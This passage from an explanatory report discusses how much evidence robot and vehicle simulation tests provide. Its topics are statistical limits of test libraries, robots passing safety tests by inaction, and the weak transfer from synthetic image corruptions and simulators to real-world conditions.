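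The calculation also assumes that the variants are independent. Suppose a tester makes 50 variants of each of 20 original scenarios. If the robot's result never differs between variants of the same scenario, the 1,000 passes count as only 20 independent passes, and the limit is 14% instead of 0.3%. Real variants usually lie between these extremes. For example, the 1,040 runs in RoboCasa-Shift come from 80 starting states in four tasks, so they provide much less information about kitchens in general than 1,040 runs in different kitchens would.

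Reusing a test library also makes it more likely that some version of the software will pass by luck. Suppose a company tests 20 versions on the same 1,000 variants, and each version has a true failure rate of 0.3%. Each version then has a 5% chance of passing every test. If their failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one version passes is 64%. The company could release that version and report no failures in 1,000 tests, although it is no safer than the other 19.

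Passing the same variants after a repair is also weak evidence, as with the repaired policies described earlier. The library is still useful for checking that old faults haven't returned. To estimate the repaired software's failure rate, the company needs variants that weren't used in the repairs, and it can use them for this purpose only once.

*Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) tests robot policies in many automatically generated scenes for a single task, which makes it hard to tune a policy to particular scenes. Developers can still tune it to the simulator, since all the generated scenes have the same physics and image style. The paper also notes that even minor differences between simulation and reality can make it hard to turn a better simulated score into better real performance.

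A search of 1,000 runs that finds no failures can be stronger or weaker evidence of safety than 1,000 random runs without a failure. It is stronger if the search is good at finding failures and tried many kinds of scenario, and weaker if it spent most of its runs on small variations of one harmless scene. The 0.3% limit doesn't apply to a search, because each run depended on the results of earlier ones. One way to judge the search is to plant known faults in the software and count how many it finds, although this measures only its ability to find faults like the planted ones.

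A robot can also pass a safety test by doing nothing. In simulation, the policies that Peng, Wang and colleagues tested without further training broke no safety rule in 78–83% of runs, but in at least half of those runs the robot never touched any of the objects in the task. After further training, two of the three policies broke rules more often overall because they attempted much more, although all three broke rules less often in the runs where they touched something. A run without violations should therefore count as evidence that a robot is safe only if the robot did something that could have gone wrong.

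### Generated changes and natural ones

Testers who add fog to an image or replace a tablecloth usually hope to learn how the robot will cope with changes that nobody designed. Early results from image classification gave reason not to assume that such tests show this. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 models in 213 test conditions. Some conditions used images altered with noise, blur or artificial snow, while others used unaltered photographs from new sources, such as neighbouring video frames or a newly collected version of the standard test set.

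Comparing scores on the changed images alone would be misleading. Suppose one model falls from 80% on ordinary images to 75% on changed ones, and another falls from 90% to 76%. The 90% model still has the higher score, but it lost far more. Taori and colleagues therefore calculate

$$\rho = \text{acc}_{\text{changed}} - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}),$$

where $\beta$ is the accuracy on changed images that standard models with the same ordinary accuracy typically reach. A model is robust in this sense only if it does better than its ordinary accuracy would predict.

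They found that robustness to artificial changes carried over little or not at all to natural ones. Training on larger and more varied sets of photographs was the main thing that helped, but it didn't always work. Of two models trained with the same 300 million images, one did 1.1 percentage points better than expected on a natural change and the other did 0.2 points worse.

A newer study of driving scenes looks more encouraging. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested models that label every pixel of a street image as road, car, person and so on. They compared the models' scores on artificially altered images with their scores on real photographs taken at night or in fog, rain or snow:

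| Artificial change | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 changes | All conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, so you can't tell from a realistic-sounding label whether a test works. The artificial snow gave the best prediction, even though it doesn't look much like real snow to a person.

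Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial changes are, on average, a reliable substitute for real ones. However, their correlations use raw scores, without subtracting what each model's accuracy in ordinary conditions would predict. Generally better models tend to score higher on both artificial and real changes, so the scores correlate even if training on artificial fog does not improve performance in real fog. Their results are therefore compatible with those of Taori and colleagues. Artificial changes can help a tester choose the better of two models, but they do not show that a particular repair will work outdoors.

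*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) also reports a smaller gain on real-world data. Pretraining one type of network on a large general dataset raised its average accuracy by 22.5 percentage points on datasets with controlled changes, but by 15.2 points on real-world datasets. The datasets also differ in difficulty, which may explain part of the gap.

For robots, the closest evidence comes from physical versions of generated changes, as in the hardware checks of RoboART and Veo. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators with a real arm, using five vision-language-action policies and nine tabletop tasks. The researchers changed the scene's appearance, the layout, the instruction's wording or the objects to be handled. They then scored how much each change hurt each policy, from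 0 for the change that hurt that policy least to 1 for the change that hurt it most. The table gives the average scores over the five policies.

| | Appearance | Layout | Wording | Unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real arm | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| REALM simulator | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| VLA-Arena simulator | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| SIMPLER simulator | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.34 | not tested |

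Only REALM ranked all four changes correctly. A developer who relied on VLA-Arena would have concluded that layout was the main problem and might have spent a month collecting demonstrations with rearranged tables, even though the real arm had more trouble with unfamiliar objects.

REALM also came closest to ranking the five policies correctly, with an average rank correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.58 for VLA-Arena and 0.40 for SIMPLER. These differences are uncertain, because with five policies a random ranking would reach 0.7 or more for a single kind of change about 12% of the time. Training the policies a little more on data from REALM raised REALM's average correlation to 0.875, presumably because the simulated images were no longer unfamiliar to them. The researchers warn that too much of this training fits a policy to fixed movements and hides how well it copes with change.

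In all these robot studies, researchers also chose the real changes, such as putting a different object on the table or rearranging it, to match options in the simulator. A home changes in ways that nobody selected, often several at once. To find out whether generated tests predict failures in homes, researchers would have to test several policies, run them in homes for some months, and compare the test results with the failures there.

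### When a simulated test is valid enough

A simulation can be useful without reproducing everything about a robot's surroundings. Steimle, Weber and Maurer (2021), in *Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results*, argue that it should be "sufficiently valid" for the purpose of the test. One driving test may need only a model that treats each pair of wheels as one, while another requires four separate wheels. They propose choosing the equipment for each test systematically, whether that is a full simulation, real hardware connected to a simulated road, or a complete vehicle.

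They also report that experts at the time commonly judged validity by comparing graphs of simulated and measured data by eye. This may be enough for an engineer looking for faults, but it usually produces no objective evidence that a third party could check. If a company uses simulations to show that its cars drive as well as a competent human, as the new UN rules require, it needs evidence that the simulations are accurate for the situations and outcomes in question. Realistic images or a high average correlation can't provide that evidence.

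The approaches reviewed by Lambertenghi and colleagues most often simulated the scene, the sensors and the vehicle's controls together. Only 50 of the 235 studies checked their approach against a reference that had real content in all three areas and included experiments on a physical vehicle or other hardware. Another 40 had no reference in any of the three. Lambertenghi and colleagues also caution that a real component adds little if it has no bearing on the claim. Recorded camera images can support a claim about detecting pedestrians, but not one about whether the car would have stopped, because the recording doesn't change when the car brakes.

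The software can also differ between the test and the vehicle. A participant in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study with several companies, reports that a model may behave differently once engineers convert it to run on the vehicle's more limited computer. If the converted software takes 0.2 s longer to respond, a car at 15 m/s travels another 3 m before it brakes. A company validating a simulated braking test on wet roads would therefore have to measure stopping distances on wet asphalt, with the software running on the car's own computer, and compare them with the simulated distances at the same speeds.
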